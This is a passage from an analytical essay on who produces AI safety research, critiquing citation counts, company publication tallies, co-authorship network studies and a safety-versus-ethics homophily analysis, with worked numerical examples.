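| Berkeley | 9,705 | 421 | 23 |
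| New York University | 7,136 | 411 | 17 |
| **Six universities** | **78,858** | **3,578** | **22** |
| Google DeepMind | 69,453 | 969 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 17,709 | 64 | 278 |
| Meta | 12,584 | 64 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 11,973 | 369 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 8,127 | 62 | 131 |
| **Five companies** | **119,845** | **1,527** | **78** |

Google DeepMind has more citations than the four most cited universities together. The other four companies have about 50,400 between them, far fewer than the six universities, so the companies lead in total citations only because of Google DeepMind. Each of the five companies has more citations per paper than any of the universities, though Microsoft, the lowest of the five, is only slightly ahead.

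After the adjustment for authorship, the universities have 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies have 255. Google DeepMind has more than any university, but the other companies don't stand out in number of papers. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Anthropic has 8,127 citations for all its research, so each university must have fewer than that for safety work.

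Research on alignment and on testing and evaluation accounts for most of the companies' safety citations. Research on ethics and bias is much more prominent among the universities' citations.

Strauss and colleagues are most concerned about what happens after a model's release. They searched all the generative AI papers for eight subjects that matter in everyday use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Universities published 217 papers on these subjects and companies published 67, or 6 and 4 per cent of their respective totals. Universities published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little to gain from publicising harm done by a product it sells. That is plausible, but a gap of two percentage points is weak evidence for it. Universities have no such product to protect, yet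 only 6 per cent of their papers cover these subjects, perhaps because they can't see how people use the models, since the companies keep those records private.

### Do citations measure concentration?

Strauss and colleagues chose eleven institutions in advance for their significant contributions to research, so the sample does not cover the whole field. It includes no nonprofits and no universities outside the United States, and it omits MATS and Mila, which led the most papers in the conference count. As a rough indication of scale, the 1,178 safety papers equal about 2 per cent of the Almanac's 56,000, although the years and definitions differ.

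The selection of institutions also determines which group has the larger total. The six universities average about 13,100 citations each, and adding four more with that many would put the universities ahead. Adding six would be enough even if each had only as many citations as New York University, the least cited of the current six. Adding companies would have the opposite effect. The group totals are therefore weak evidence of whether companies or universities dominate, and comparisons between single institutions are more informative.

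Within the sample, citations are somewhat more concentrated than papers. The Herfindahl index for all generative AI research is 0.13 for papers, equivalent to between seven and eight institutions with equal shares, and 0.17 for citations, equivalent to about six. With eleven institutions, the lowest possible value is 0.09.

A few famous papers can also dominate a citation total. The best-known paper on training language models with human feedback, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, has about 13,000 citations but is missing from the data. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by 73 per cent, so the published figures understate the companies' lead. A few papers have a similar effect on a smaller scale in medicine, where the companies' 9 papers have 1,239 citations and the universities' 53 have 880. Ranking by citations alone would put companies ahead in research on medical uses of generative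 AI, even though universities wrote about six times as many papers.

Citations to safety papers are also hard to interpret. Researchers first developed training from human feedback as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Many people who cite such a paper are presumably trying to build a better product. Strauss and colleagues say that alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent, and concede that citations don't measure originality, since companies often refine ideas that began in universities.

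Counting highly cited papers instead of adding up citations limits the effect of a single hit, because a paper with 13,000 citations counts the same as one just above the threshold. The companies' lead can disappear under this method. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's data for 2018 to 2023, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most AI safety articles, but Carnegie Mellon came first when only highly cited articles were counted. The observatory's broad definition of AI safety and its poor coverage of newer companies could explain part of the difference.

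Strauss and colleagues give a better argument for the companies' influence in a footnote. They estimate that, allowing for topic, the probability of a paper being among the most cited 1 per cent is under 2 per cent for university papers and around 9 per cent for company papers. Popular topics alone therefore don't explain the companies' advantage. Its exact size is uncertain, because only about 94 of the 9,439 papers can be in the top 1 per cent and the model spreads them over as many as 18 combinations of topic and sector. The estimate also covers only the most cited papers, and an ordinary company paper may be cited no more than an ordinary university paper.

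The available evidence suggests that companies inflate their citations only slightly by citing one another. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers AI research in general, reports that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded work only 2 per cent more often than papers with other funding do. That difference is too small to account for an average citation count more than three times as high. The same study found that the industry-funded share of papers has fallen by 14 per cent since 2020, while other researchers' engagement with those papers has grown.

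The citation figures are decent evidence that a few companies get disproportionate attention, which matters if the worry is that their choices set the agenda for everyone else. The figures don't show that these companies do most of the work. Strauss and colleagues also write that corporations carry out the vast majority of AI research today, which is hard to reconcile with data in which six universities have 70 per cent of the credits.

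### What the companies publish themselves

Delaney, Guest and Williams, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, searched by hand for safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found 80. Their search covers January 2022 to July 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. They went through the companies' websites and looked for preprints with a safety-related term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then read titles and abstracts to select papers about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse.

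The first version of their report, from September 2024, includes 61 papers. Faulty code had left some out, and the corrected version, from 25 September, includes 80.

In the first version, 21 of the 61 papers were about improving human feedback, 17 about interpretability, 8 about robustness and 7 about safety evaluations. One was about model organisms, and none were about control, unlearning (making a model worse at chosen dangerous tasks) or the risks of several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues argued that companies prefer research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. Research on human feedback does all three to some extent. They also warned that companies leave some safety research unpublished, for instance because it would help competitors or attackers.

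The count of eighty is probably too low. In an online discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research estimated that the data missed about half of it. A co-author replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search terms in their titles and were not linked from the company's website. He declined to add them because that would have treated the companies inconsistently. The paper did count Anthropic's informal research updates, because Anthropic's website called them papers. Comparisons between the three companies are therefore unreliable.

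Delaney and colleagues counted only the leading companies' papers, so their small total can't show by itself that most safety research comes from elsewhere, though another reader took it as strong evidence of this. The conference count does support that view, because the same three companies appear on at most a tenth of its safety papers. Strauss and colleagues reused Delaney and colleagues' lists for Anthropic and OpenAI, so their study is not an independent check on either side.

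*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) later estimated the share of each company's published work that is about safety. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog going back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's going back to 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a curve to the results for each company. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic.

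The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke had not searched. All three companies also publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so Finke's totals leave out much of their non-safety work. Google DeepMind's total includes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, too few for a reliable trend. Finke himself called the link between his measurement and what he wanted to know dubious. The count can't be used to rank the companies by their commitment to safety, and it doesn't measure how much of the field's research they produce.

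### Papers written together

Comparing companies with universities treats them as separate producers, which makes sense only if they rarely write papers together. Strauss and colleagues say in a footnote that they found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between their two groups, but they give no number, and readers can't calculate one from their tables. The university and company papers add up to exactly 9,439, so Strauss and colleagues must have either put each joint paper in one group or counted it twice.

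Their other figures suggest a good deal of outside collaboration. Adjusting for authorship reduces the companies' 383 safety papers to 255, so about a third of the authorship belongs to people outside the company. Some may work at nonprofits or other companies, but many could be at universities that are not among the six. So a paper by Google and the University of Toronto doesn't count as co-authorship between the two groups. A paper whose only link between sectors is a professor with a part-time job at Google doesn't count either, since each author is counted under one affiliation.

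A much larger study of AI research in general found that joint papers are common. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected 127,065 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model sort them by their authors' affiliations. In 2025, 18,335 papers had only academic authors, 2,594 had only company authors and 7,441 had both. So about three out of four papers with a known company author also had an academic one. For another 16,462 papers, the affiliations were missing or unclear.

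Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of the unclear papers from each year by hand and assumed that the rest were similar. On that basis, joint papers made up about 27 per cent of the total in 2021 and 28 per cent in 2025. With such a small sample, the 2025 figure could be off by five points in either direction, so all one can say is that there is no sign of a large change.

Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless conclude that collaboration between the sectors is suppressed, because they compare the share of joint papers with what random mixing would produce. Their index is

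NCI = observed share of joint papers / expected share of joint papers

The expected share of joint papers comes from keeping the number of authors on each paper and drawing every author at random from the whole field. Suppose that a fifth of all authors work at companies and the rest at universities. A paper with five authors then has a 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, chance of being purely academic and almost no chance of being purely corporate, so 67 per cent of such papers should be joint. If the real share is 27 per cent, the index is 27/67, or 0.4.

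However, an index below 1 is almost inevitable, because people mostly write with nearby colleagues and students. Universities in France and Germany would also score below 1, as would two departments of the same university. Maganur and Kejriwal do not compare the company-university index with the index for pairs of universities, which would be necessary to show that something specific keeps companies and universities from collaborating. Their finding that most company papers also have academic authors is more informative.

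The share of joint papers also depends heavily on the subject. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that 11 per cent of machine learning papers from 2020 to 2024 involved industry collaboration, a significant drop from earlier years. In research on the web and information retrieval, the share was 40 to 60 per cent. Figures for AI in general are therefore a poor guide to the share in safety research.

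The closest recent evidence on safety research specifically is the 2026 conference count *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Google DeepMind has only a supporting role in 65 (61 per cent) of the safety papers it appears on. The project attributes such gaps between appearing on papers and leading them to company researchers who co-author and mentor work led by others. Some of the lead institutions are fellowships such as MATS, so universities led at most 65 of these papers.

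## A network of 200 hand-picked AI safety papers

Joint papers also show which people and institutions connect companies with universities. In 2026, social science PhD students at Columbia University mapped these connections in *What holds AI safety together?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. They analyzed 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They concluded that frontier companies do a lot of research but are surprisingly insular, that universities are the most central institutions, and that a small group of researchers with several affiliations holds the network together. They also asked readers to help correct the data and promised a follow-up with updated graphs, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026, so these are still first-draft results.

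### Choosing the papers

The students wanted the corpus to represent what practitioners consider the canon, so they compiled it by hand. They began with landmark papers and found more by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (a related site for technical work) and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked the collection against four reading lists: LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's syllabus for an AI safety course at Harvard, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. They don't say how many of the 200 papers appear on those lists.

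Hand-picking avoids some problems of automatic searches. A paper on driving software is unlikely to be included, and a famous paper can be included whether or not it contains the words "AI safety". The students also published the full list, so anyone can check it. However, searching for prominent researchers brings in more of their papers, and each extra paper makes its author look more central. The reading lists are a weak safeguard against this, since the people who compile them know the same prominent names. Two of the four lists also come from Berkeley and Harvard, which could bias the study towards its finding that elite universities are at the centre.

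Several readers thought the corpus was too small. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. This reader estimated that adding all the papers listed on the websites of MATS and similar organisations would bring in 400 to 500, many of them not among the 200. Another suggested being much less selective and reporting whether the results changed. The students agreed that this would be an important check and plan to do it eventually. They had considered a quantitative selection rule from the start, but worried that keywords would distort the picture of a fragmented, interdisciplinary field.

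Expanding the corpus as the first reader proposes would make fellowships look central, because they keep good lists of their papers and university departments mostly don't. The 2,328 safety papers from the machine-learning conferences would be a better test, because nobody chose them for their authors or institutions.

A reader called josh l objected that the corpus reflects one community's idea of the canon, and suggested adding a network of citations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 citations. The students replied that any hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinion, which was why they had asked for comments. They had decided against citations because it is hard to adjust them for a paper's age in a fast-moving field, and because a citation can be critical. That is a reasonable choice for a study of who works with whom, but it doesn't answer the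 objection about the canon. The results describe co-authorship on 200 well-known papers, and it is unclear how far they apply to other researchers.

### Authors with more than one affiliation

Over 95 per cent of the authors belong to the giant component, a high share even for an established science. The students take this as a sign of a densely connected community, but the search method itself would produce a large component, because a paper found by looking up a prominent researcher is likely to share at least that researcher with a paper already in the corpus. At most 90 authors are outside the component, about as many as ten papers with an average number of authors would have.

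Academic and company authors form distinct clusters within the component. The students' main finding is that the authors linking these clusters tend to have more than one affiliation across their papers. Such authors make up less than 10 per cent of the total but over 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them moved in mid-career rather than leaving academia as graduate students after their first publications.

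These percentages can't both be right if "above the 75th percentile" means a quarter of all authors. A quarter of 1,815 is about 454 people, and 60 per cent of that is 272, but at most 181 authors have more than one affiliation. For both percentages to be right, the group above the 75th percentile can have no more than 301 members, or a sixth of all authors.

The most likely explanation is that more than three-quarters of the authors have a betweenness of zero. The 75th percentile is then also zero, and the group above it is everyone who lies on a shortest path between two other authors. An author with only one paper always scores zero when paths are counted in steps, because that paper links all their co-authors directly to one another. The corpus must contain many such authors. If the average paper had 12 authors, there would be 2,400 author slots for 1,815 people, so at most 585 people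 could have a second paper.

An author needs at least two papers to list different institutions on different papers, and at least two to have any betweenness. Authors with several affiliations would therefore be overrepresented among those with high betweenness even if changing jobs had no effect on who connects the field.

The six-author example shows how this happens. Suppose C leaves the company after paper 1 and writes paper 2 as a member of the university. C is now the only author with two affiliations, so authors with two affiliations make up a sixth of all authors but half of those with any betweenness. C's betweenness is still six, because the calculation ignores employers.

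The students say that the overrepresentation holds at every threshold they tried, but don't give the other figures. The number of papers could also explain it. Someone with eight papers in ten years has had more chances to change employers and to link separate groups than someone with two. In other sciences, people who publish more also tend to have higher betweenness. In Newman's astrophysics network of about 16,700 people, four of the ten most prolific authors were also among the ten with the highest betweenness, and in condensed matter physics, three were.

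A fairer test would compare people who moved with people who stayed but wrote as many papers. The movers would quite plausibly still have an advantage, since a new job usually brings new co-authors, but it would probably be much smaller than the gap between 60 and 10 per cent suggests. Some of the affiliations may also not involve a move, for instance if a professor has a part-time position at a company.

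Academics also hold more of the top places than their share of the network would predict. The students suggest that a few superstar researchers have an outsized influence on collaboration. But a professor who supervises many students and co-authors their papers would rank high even without unusual influence. A few clear leaders are also normal. Newman found that the authors with the highest betweenness were well ahead of those in second place, who were well ahead of those in third.

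One could test the claim that a small group holds the network together by deleting the authors with several affiliations and seeing whether the giant component breaks up. Deleting most of the people with two or more papers would break up almost any co-authorship network, so the test would need a comparison, such as deleting the same number of single-affiliation authors with similar output. *Tie Strength Distribution in Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2014) ran a similar test on ties in four fields, including astrophysics and network science. Removing the strongest ties split those networks faster than removing the weakest, so close and repeated collaborations did more to connect them than occasional ones.

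### How much a long author list counts

For a paper with n authors, the students weight each tie by 1/√(n − 1) instead of Newman's 1/(n − 1), which *Tie Strength Distribution in Scientific Collaboration Networks* describes as a widely accepted standard. The gap between the two grows with the author list:

| Authors on the paper | Ties | Each tie, 1/√(n − 1) | Whole paper | Each tie, 1/(n − 1) | Whole paper |
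|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.35 | 12.7 | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| 101 | 5,050 | 0.1 | 505 | 0.01 | 50.5 |

A paper with 101 authors has as much total weight as 40 nine-author papers under the square root, and as much as 11 under Newman's formula.

It isn't clear whether this affected the betweenness scores, because the students don't explain how they calculated them. If their software measured paths in steps, the weights made no difference to the ranking. If it converted weights into distances, as Newman did, two members of the 101-author team would be 10 units apart instead of 100, while co-authors on a two-person paper would still be 1 unit apart. Shortest paths would then run through large teams more often than under Newman's formula, and members of those teams who also publish elsewhere would score higher.

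### Many papers and a low rank

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most papers in the network of institutions. This fits the citation figures better than it fits the Almanac, where none of the three is among the ten largest producers. Frontier companies seem to write a larger share of the papers that practitioners consider important than of AI safety papers in general.

But the three companies rank much lower in eigenvector centrality, where elite universities lead. The students take this as a sign that the companies' research is more insular than that of universities and nonprofits. Part of the gap, however, comes from how the network is built.

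In the students' formula for institutional ties, ln(1 + a × b), the product a × b is the number of pairs of authors from different institutions. A ten-author paper split five to five has almost three times as many such pairs as one split nine to one (25 against 9), but the logarithm reduces the ratio between their scores to 1.4 (3.26 against 2.30). A long company paper with one outside author can also count for more than a smaller, balanced one, since 49 company authors and one university author add ln 50, or 3.91.

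A paper written entirely by one company's staff adds no tie strength, however many authors it has, while a paper by many institutions adds a lot. For example, a statement of research priorities signed by one professor from each of ten universities would produce 45 ties of ln 2, or 0.69, for a total of 31.2. Each university would gain 6.2 from its one author, nearly twice what each partner gets from the five-to-five project.

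A small invented network shows how this affects the rankings. Four universities write one paper together, with one author from each. A company writes ten papers, eight alone and two with one of those universities, and each of those two has one author from each institution. If that university's eigenvector score is 1, the company scores 0.59, while the other three universities score 0.73 each, although they have only one paper each.

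The company's score would still be 0.59 if it had written only the two joint papers, so eigenvector centrality can't distinguish a company that works mostly alone from one that works only with partners. The score is high for institutions whose partners also have many partners, and a university that joins large multi-university papers gets many such partners at once.

The centrality ranking is poor evidence of insularity, which is easier to measure by the share of a company's papers that have outside authors. The students don't report that share. The conference count and the AI preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal studied both suggest it is substantial, but neither includes much of what companies publish only on their own websites, where purely internal work may be more common. The 200-paper corpus draws partly on such informal channels, so the companies could well be more insular in it than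 at conferences.

The affiliations that authors list are another problem. The reader who brought up MATS suggested that universities might look central because fellowships borrow mentors from elsewhere, and the students agreed that this needs checking. Suppose two fellows list their respective universities and their mentor lists DeepMind. Their paper then creates three ties of 0.69, one between each pair of institutions. If both fellows had listed MATS, the paper would create one tie of ln 3, or 1.10, between MATS and DeepMind, and neither university would gain a tie.

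The same habit could inflate the number of authors with several affiliations. A doctoral student who lists a university on one paper and a fellowship on the next counts as connecting two institutions without having changed jobs. The students said they would look for a way to show which of these authors are mentors or have fellowship links. Correcting the affiliations would probably lower the centrality of universities and raise that of nonprofits. The effect on companies is hard to guess, because they would exchange university partners for fellowship partners.

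Another reader noticed that Anthropic is close to Oxford on the map and DeepMind is close to Berkeley. The reader attributed this to Anthropic's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and to Google's roots in academic computer science. The students said they should look into it. But the map covers 363 institutions and only 200 papers, so one or two joint papers could be enough to place two institutions close together.

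### Mixing between types of institution

The giant component of the institutional network contains 347 of the 363 institutions (95.6 per cent). Its assortativity is 0.087, close to the 0 that random mixing would give. For comparison, Newman calculated 0.621 for mixing by race among sexual partners in San Francisco. The students say the low figure supports their intuition that collaboration across institutions holds AI safety together.

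They don't state what kind of assortativity they measured. It is presumably by institution type (university, company, nonprofit and so on), since they go on to discuss ties between institutions of the same type. Assortativity can also refer to whether well-connected institutions work with other well-connected ones. That kind was positive in all the social networks listed in *Mixing patterns and community structure in networks*, but it would not measure how sectors mix.

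A hypothetical set of 100 ties between institutions illustrates the students' assortativity, assuming it is by type. Forty ties join two universities, 11 join two nonprofits, 25 join a company and a university, 20 join a nonprofit and a university, and 4 join a company and a nonprofit. None joins two companies. In this example, 51 per cent of the ties are within a type, against 46 per cent if the same tie ends were paired at random, so the assortativity is 0.085. A value like the students' thus means a very slight preference for one's own type. That preference is probably not pure chance. Newman's formula gives an error of about 0.03 for this mix of types even with only 346 ties, the fewest that could connect 347 institutions, though it treats ties from the same paper as independent.

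A low average can also hide strong preferences. In the invented network, companies make 86 per cent of their ties with universities, compared with 62 or 63 per cent under random pairing, and nonprofits have twice as many ties with one another as expected by chance. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five networks of 40 points and 160 ties that all have an overall assortativity of 0 but very different local patterns. Separate figures for companies, universities and nonprofits would be more informative than the single number.

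The institutional network also leaves out most of the evidence for separation, because reducing each company or university to a single point removes every tie between its members. In the original six-author example, assortativity among the authors is 0.71, which suggests strong division. The institutional network built from the same three papers has only one tie, between the company and the university. Its assortativity is therefore −1, the lowest possible value, which suggests as much mixing as possible.

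This explains why the students found both distinct clusters of academic and company authors and almost random mixing among institutions. It also weakens their argument that dense clusters of the same type, with ties between different types, would be unexpected both in a unified field and in separate but overlapping communities. The number for institutions is close to what a unified field would produce, and the author clusters are what one would expect in any field where people write mostly with their colleagues.

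### A trading zone

The students propose that AI safety is less a unified field than a trading zone. The historian of science Peter Galison introduced the term to explain how physicists with different theories could work with one another and with engineers. He argued that two groups can agree on rules for an exchange even if they disagree about what the exchanged objects mean. For example, the physicists and engineers who developed radar during the Second World War shared the idea of an equivalent circuit, which the physicists treated as part of field theory and the engineers as an addition to their radio toolkit. Such groups gradually build up a simplified common language, much as traders with different native languages do.

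According to the students, institutions from different sectors in AI safety exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy without interfering with each other's autonomy. For example, a university might get access to a company's model and the company the credibility of an independent co-author.

That is a plausible account of many joint projects, but most of it can't be confirmed from the network, because bylines don't record such exchanges. A collaboration is a trading zone in Galison's sense only if the two sides also understand the work differently. A company might see a paper on model evaluation as a way to get a product approved for release, while its academic co-authors see it as a contribution to measurement. Only interviews or the participants' own writings could establish such a difference.

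Researchers who change jobs fit the metaphor less well than they seem to. In the version of the example where C moves, paper 2 has only university authors, so the institutional network has no tie. The author network is still connected through C, but the company and the university never worked together; the university just hired C. Much of what looks like exchange between sectors could be people changing jobs in the ordinary way and staying linked to their old co-authors in the network.

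*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, listed for the American Sociological Association's meeting on 9 August 2026, develops the same idea with more kinds of evidence and appears to come from the same project. Its abstract describes three studies. The first examines how AI safety experiments make speculative risks tangible, for instance by building a small version of a danger or proving that a feared behaviour can occur. The second maps collaboration in a hand-picked corpus and finds that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect academia and industry. The third examines how job advertisements describe employers and candidates when it is unclear what the work involves.

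The abstract calls AI safety a space between fields. In sociology, a field is an area of activity with its own rules and idea of success, such as academic science or the technology business. Columbia University's *Gil Eyal* describes the spaces between fields as a long-standing interest of Eyal, a sociologist at the students' own university. The abstract presents the contradictions and ambiguities of AI safety as productive rather than as signs of immaturity or deception. The experiments and job advertisements could provide evidence about meaning that co-authorship lacks. However, the abstract gives no figures, so it does not settle the questions about the network.

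The greatest weakness of the trading-zone interpretation is the lack of a comparison field. Research networks commonly have a few connectors and many peripheral members. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026), which covers AI projects funded by the US government's medical research agency, found that most universities had very low betweenness and that a small number connected the different clusters. Dependence on a few connectors therefore isn't unique to AI safety, but because that network consists of universities, it can't show whether people who move between sectors are equally important in medical AI.

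The students want to add a comparison and have considered another area of computer science, or a new technology with strong ties to industry, such as blockchain incentive design. When a reader asked about research that makes AI more capable, the students said it would make a richer comparison but a weaker outside check. Capabilities research involves many of the same companies, so it could show whether they collaborate more or less on safety than on the rest of their work. Blockchain research could show whether any new field with well-funded companies and interested academics develops a similar network, in which case the pattern would need no explanation specific to AI safety.

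## The network between safety and ethics researchers

The trading-zone idea concerns sectors, such as companies and universities. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped the links between them. People who study the dangers of AI also disagree about which dangers matter. AI ethics is the study of harms that AI systems cause now or could cause soon, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody can appeal. Ethics researchers often object that speculation about superhuman machines diverts money and attention from people hurt by existing systems. Some engineers reply that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

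Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separately safety and ethics researchers work. They conclude from 6,442 conference papers that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one group and that the links between the groups depend on a handful of people. Some separation is almost certainly real, but the way they labelled authors inflates the 83.1 per cent, and their tests of how fragile the links are mostly detect features that any co-authorship network has.

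### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

Roytburg and Miller collected the proceedings of twelve venues from 2020 to 2025: four machine-learning conferences, five outlets for research on language processing, and three specialised conferences. The specialised conferences were AIES and FAccT, which cover ethics, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. They also argued that gathering preprints would require following links from author to author, which would build connections into the data.

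A program first searched papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, it found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, therefore used the title and abstract of every paper that passed to classify whether its main contribution was to safety or ethics.

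| Venue | All papers | After the keyword search | After the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing outlets | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 |
| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 |
| SaTML | 130 | 115 | 112 |
| **Total as published** | **102,329** | **11,831** | **6,442** |

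(The rows of the middle column add up to 11,746, so one of its figures is slightly wrong.)

The language model rejected 2 per cent of the candidates from ICLR and 47 per cent of those from NeurIPS, although the two conferences publish much the same kind of work. The final shares are similar, at 6 and 7 per cent of all papers, so the keyword search may explain the difference in rejection rates. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report this as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that figure is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120. A true kappa would be lower because it corrects for agreement by chance.

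The study was released as a preprint in December 2025 and published on 15 July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which aims to bring the two fields together. The main results are the same in both versions. The proceedings version adds a link to the code and data, and a count of papers by year, which rises from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024 and drops to 1,275 in 2025. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available, so the drop does not indicate waning interest. The proceedings version omits the appendices, which contain the keyword lists, the filtering figures above and some very important distances between authors.

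### How a paper becomes a safety paper

The labels in the network come from the keywords, although the language model also assigned a category. A paper's score is its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A score of 1 makes a paper pure safety (2,874 papers), 0 makes it pure ethics (2,959), and anything in between makes it mixed (609).

Some terms on the safety list are ordinary words, such as "testing" and "validation", so an audit of a hiring system that mentions testing can count as mixed. The list also includes "explainability", so a paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as pure safety. "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" is an ethics term, so a simple text search would find both in any paper that contains "AI transparency".

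An independent classification supports Roytburg and Miller's ethics label much better than their safety label. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how safety research treats racial harm, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. For the 4,317 papers that also appear in Roytburg and Miller's data, the models' classifications matched 81 per cent of the ethics labels but only 27 per cent of the safety labels. The models put another 31 per cent of the papers labelled safety in a class for reliability and explanation of ordinary systems, and 32 per cent in general machine learning.

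The disagreement over reliability is a matter of definition, since Silva deliberately counts only research on highly capable systems as safety. The 32 per cent is more worrying because it includes papers that use safety words in another sense, for example on "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a program stays close to the data it learned from. Many of the safety researchers in the network therefore probably work on dependable machine learning and have no part in the dispute the study is about.

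### Half the authors are mixed

An author's score combines the keyword counts of all that author's papers. The corpus has 20,690 authors, but 16,126 of them wrote only one paper in it. Roytburg and Miller dropped these people from the author network because it would otherwise be too sparse, which left 4,564. In the six-author example, the same rule would remove everyone except C and D, along with all six within-group ties.

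It also changes the mix of labels:

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with one paper (dropped) | 8,401 (52%) | 6,261 (39%) | 1,464 (9%) |
| Authors with two or more papers (kept) | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

Prolific researchers could be classified as mixed more often without being more open-minded than others, because a single ethics term in one paper is enough to make a safety researcher mixed, and each further paper is another chance to use one. Still, more than half of the people in the author network are neither pure safety nor pure ethics, so Roytburg and Miller can't be right to explain the 83.1 per cent as collaboration between authors who work exclusively on one or the other.

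### Where the 83.1 per cent comes from

Roytburg and Miller give three figures for homophily, the share of ties within a group: 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. It looks wrong that the overall figure is higher than both of its parts. The reason is that a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts against both groups, but only once in the total. Let s be the number of ties within safety, e the number within ethics and x the number between them. Then

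s / (s + x) = 0.735, so s = 2.77x

e / (e + x) = 0.682, so e = 2.14x

(s + e) / (s + e + x) = 4.92 / 5.92 = 0.831

The overall figure thus follows from the other two. The same sum gives the overall homophily in every row of their results, for both authors and papers, to within rounding.

The three numbers also give the assortativity, which they don't report. Safety authors have 55.3 per cent of the tie ends and ethics authors 44.7 per cent, so random pairing would produce a homophily of 0.506, and

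r = (0.831 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.66

That is a high value, slightly above the 0.62 in Newman's San Francisco data.

The sum works only if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors, or one of each, which leaves no third group for the 2,328 mixed authors. But they can't have been excluded from the network. Pure safety authors have only papers with a score of 1 and pure ethics authors have only papers with a score of 0, so the two can never have written a paper together. Without the mixed authors, no tie would cross between the groups and homophily would be 100 per cent.

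Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned mixed authors to one side, presumably the one they were closer to. They don't explain this step, but it should be possible to check it in their published code. If they did this, the 83.1 per cent figure is for people who lean towards safety or ethics, and every tie between the groups involves at least one mixed author.

### Why the labels inflate the result

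Roytburg and Miller use the same papers to decide which authors have a tie and which group each author belongs to. This is a problem because a paper that two authors share pushes both of their labels in the same direction. In the extreme case, an author with only safety papers cannot have a tie to an author with only ethics papers.

Homophily can be high even when researchers have no preference about whom they work with or on what. In a hypothetical field with no division, everyone writes two papers, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If an author has one of each, the paper with more keywords decides the author's label. Two people who share one paper will then have the same label two-thirds of the time, and two people who share both papers will always have the same label. If half of the co-author pairs share one paper and half share both, homophily is 83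 per cent.

The coin-toss field is far simpler than the real one, and its half-and-half split was chosen to give a familiar number. Many real researchers have more than two papers, which weakens the effect, because a single shared paper has little influence on the label of someone with twenty. The example shows that a homophily of 83 per cent is compatible with anything from no division to a deep one, but it doesn't prove that the separation is an illusion.

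Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels 1,000 times and found that the real homophily was far above chance (p well below 0.01). This doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling gives co-authors unrelated labels, whereas real co-authors' labels are always based partly on a paper they share. In the coin-toss field, shuffling would lower homophily from 83 to 50 per cent, so the division would appear highly significant. Their other test, which rewires the ties, also removes the link between co-authors' labels and their shared papers.

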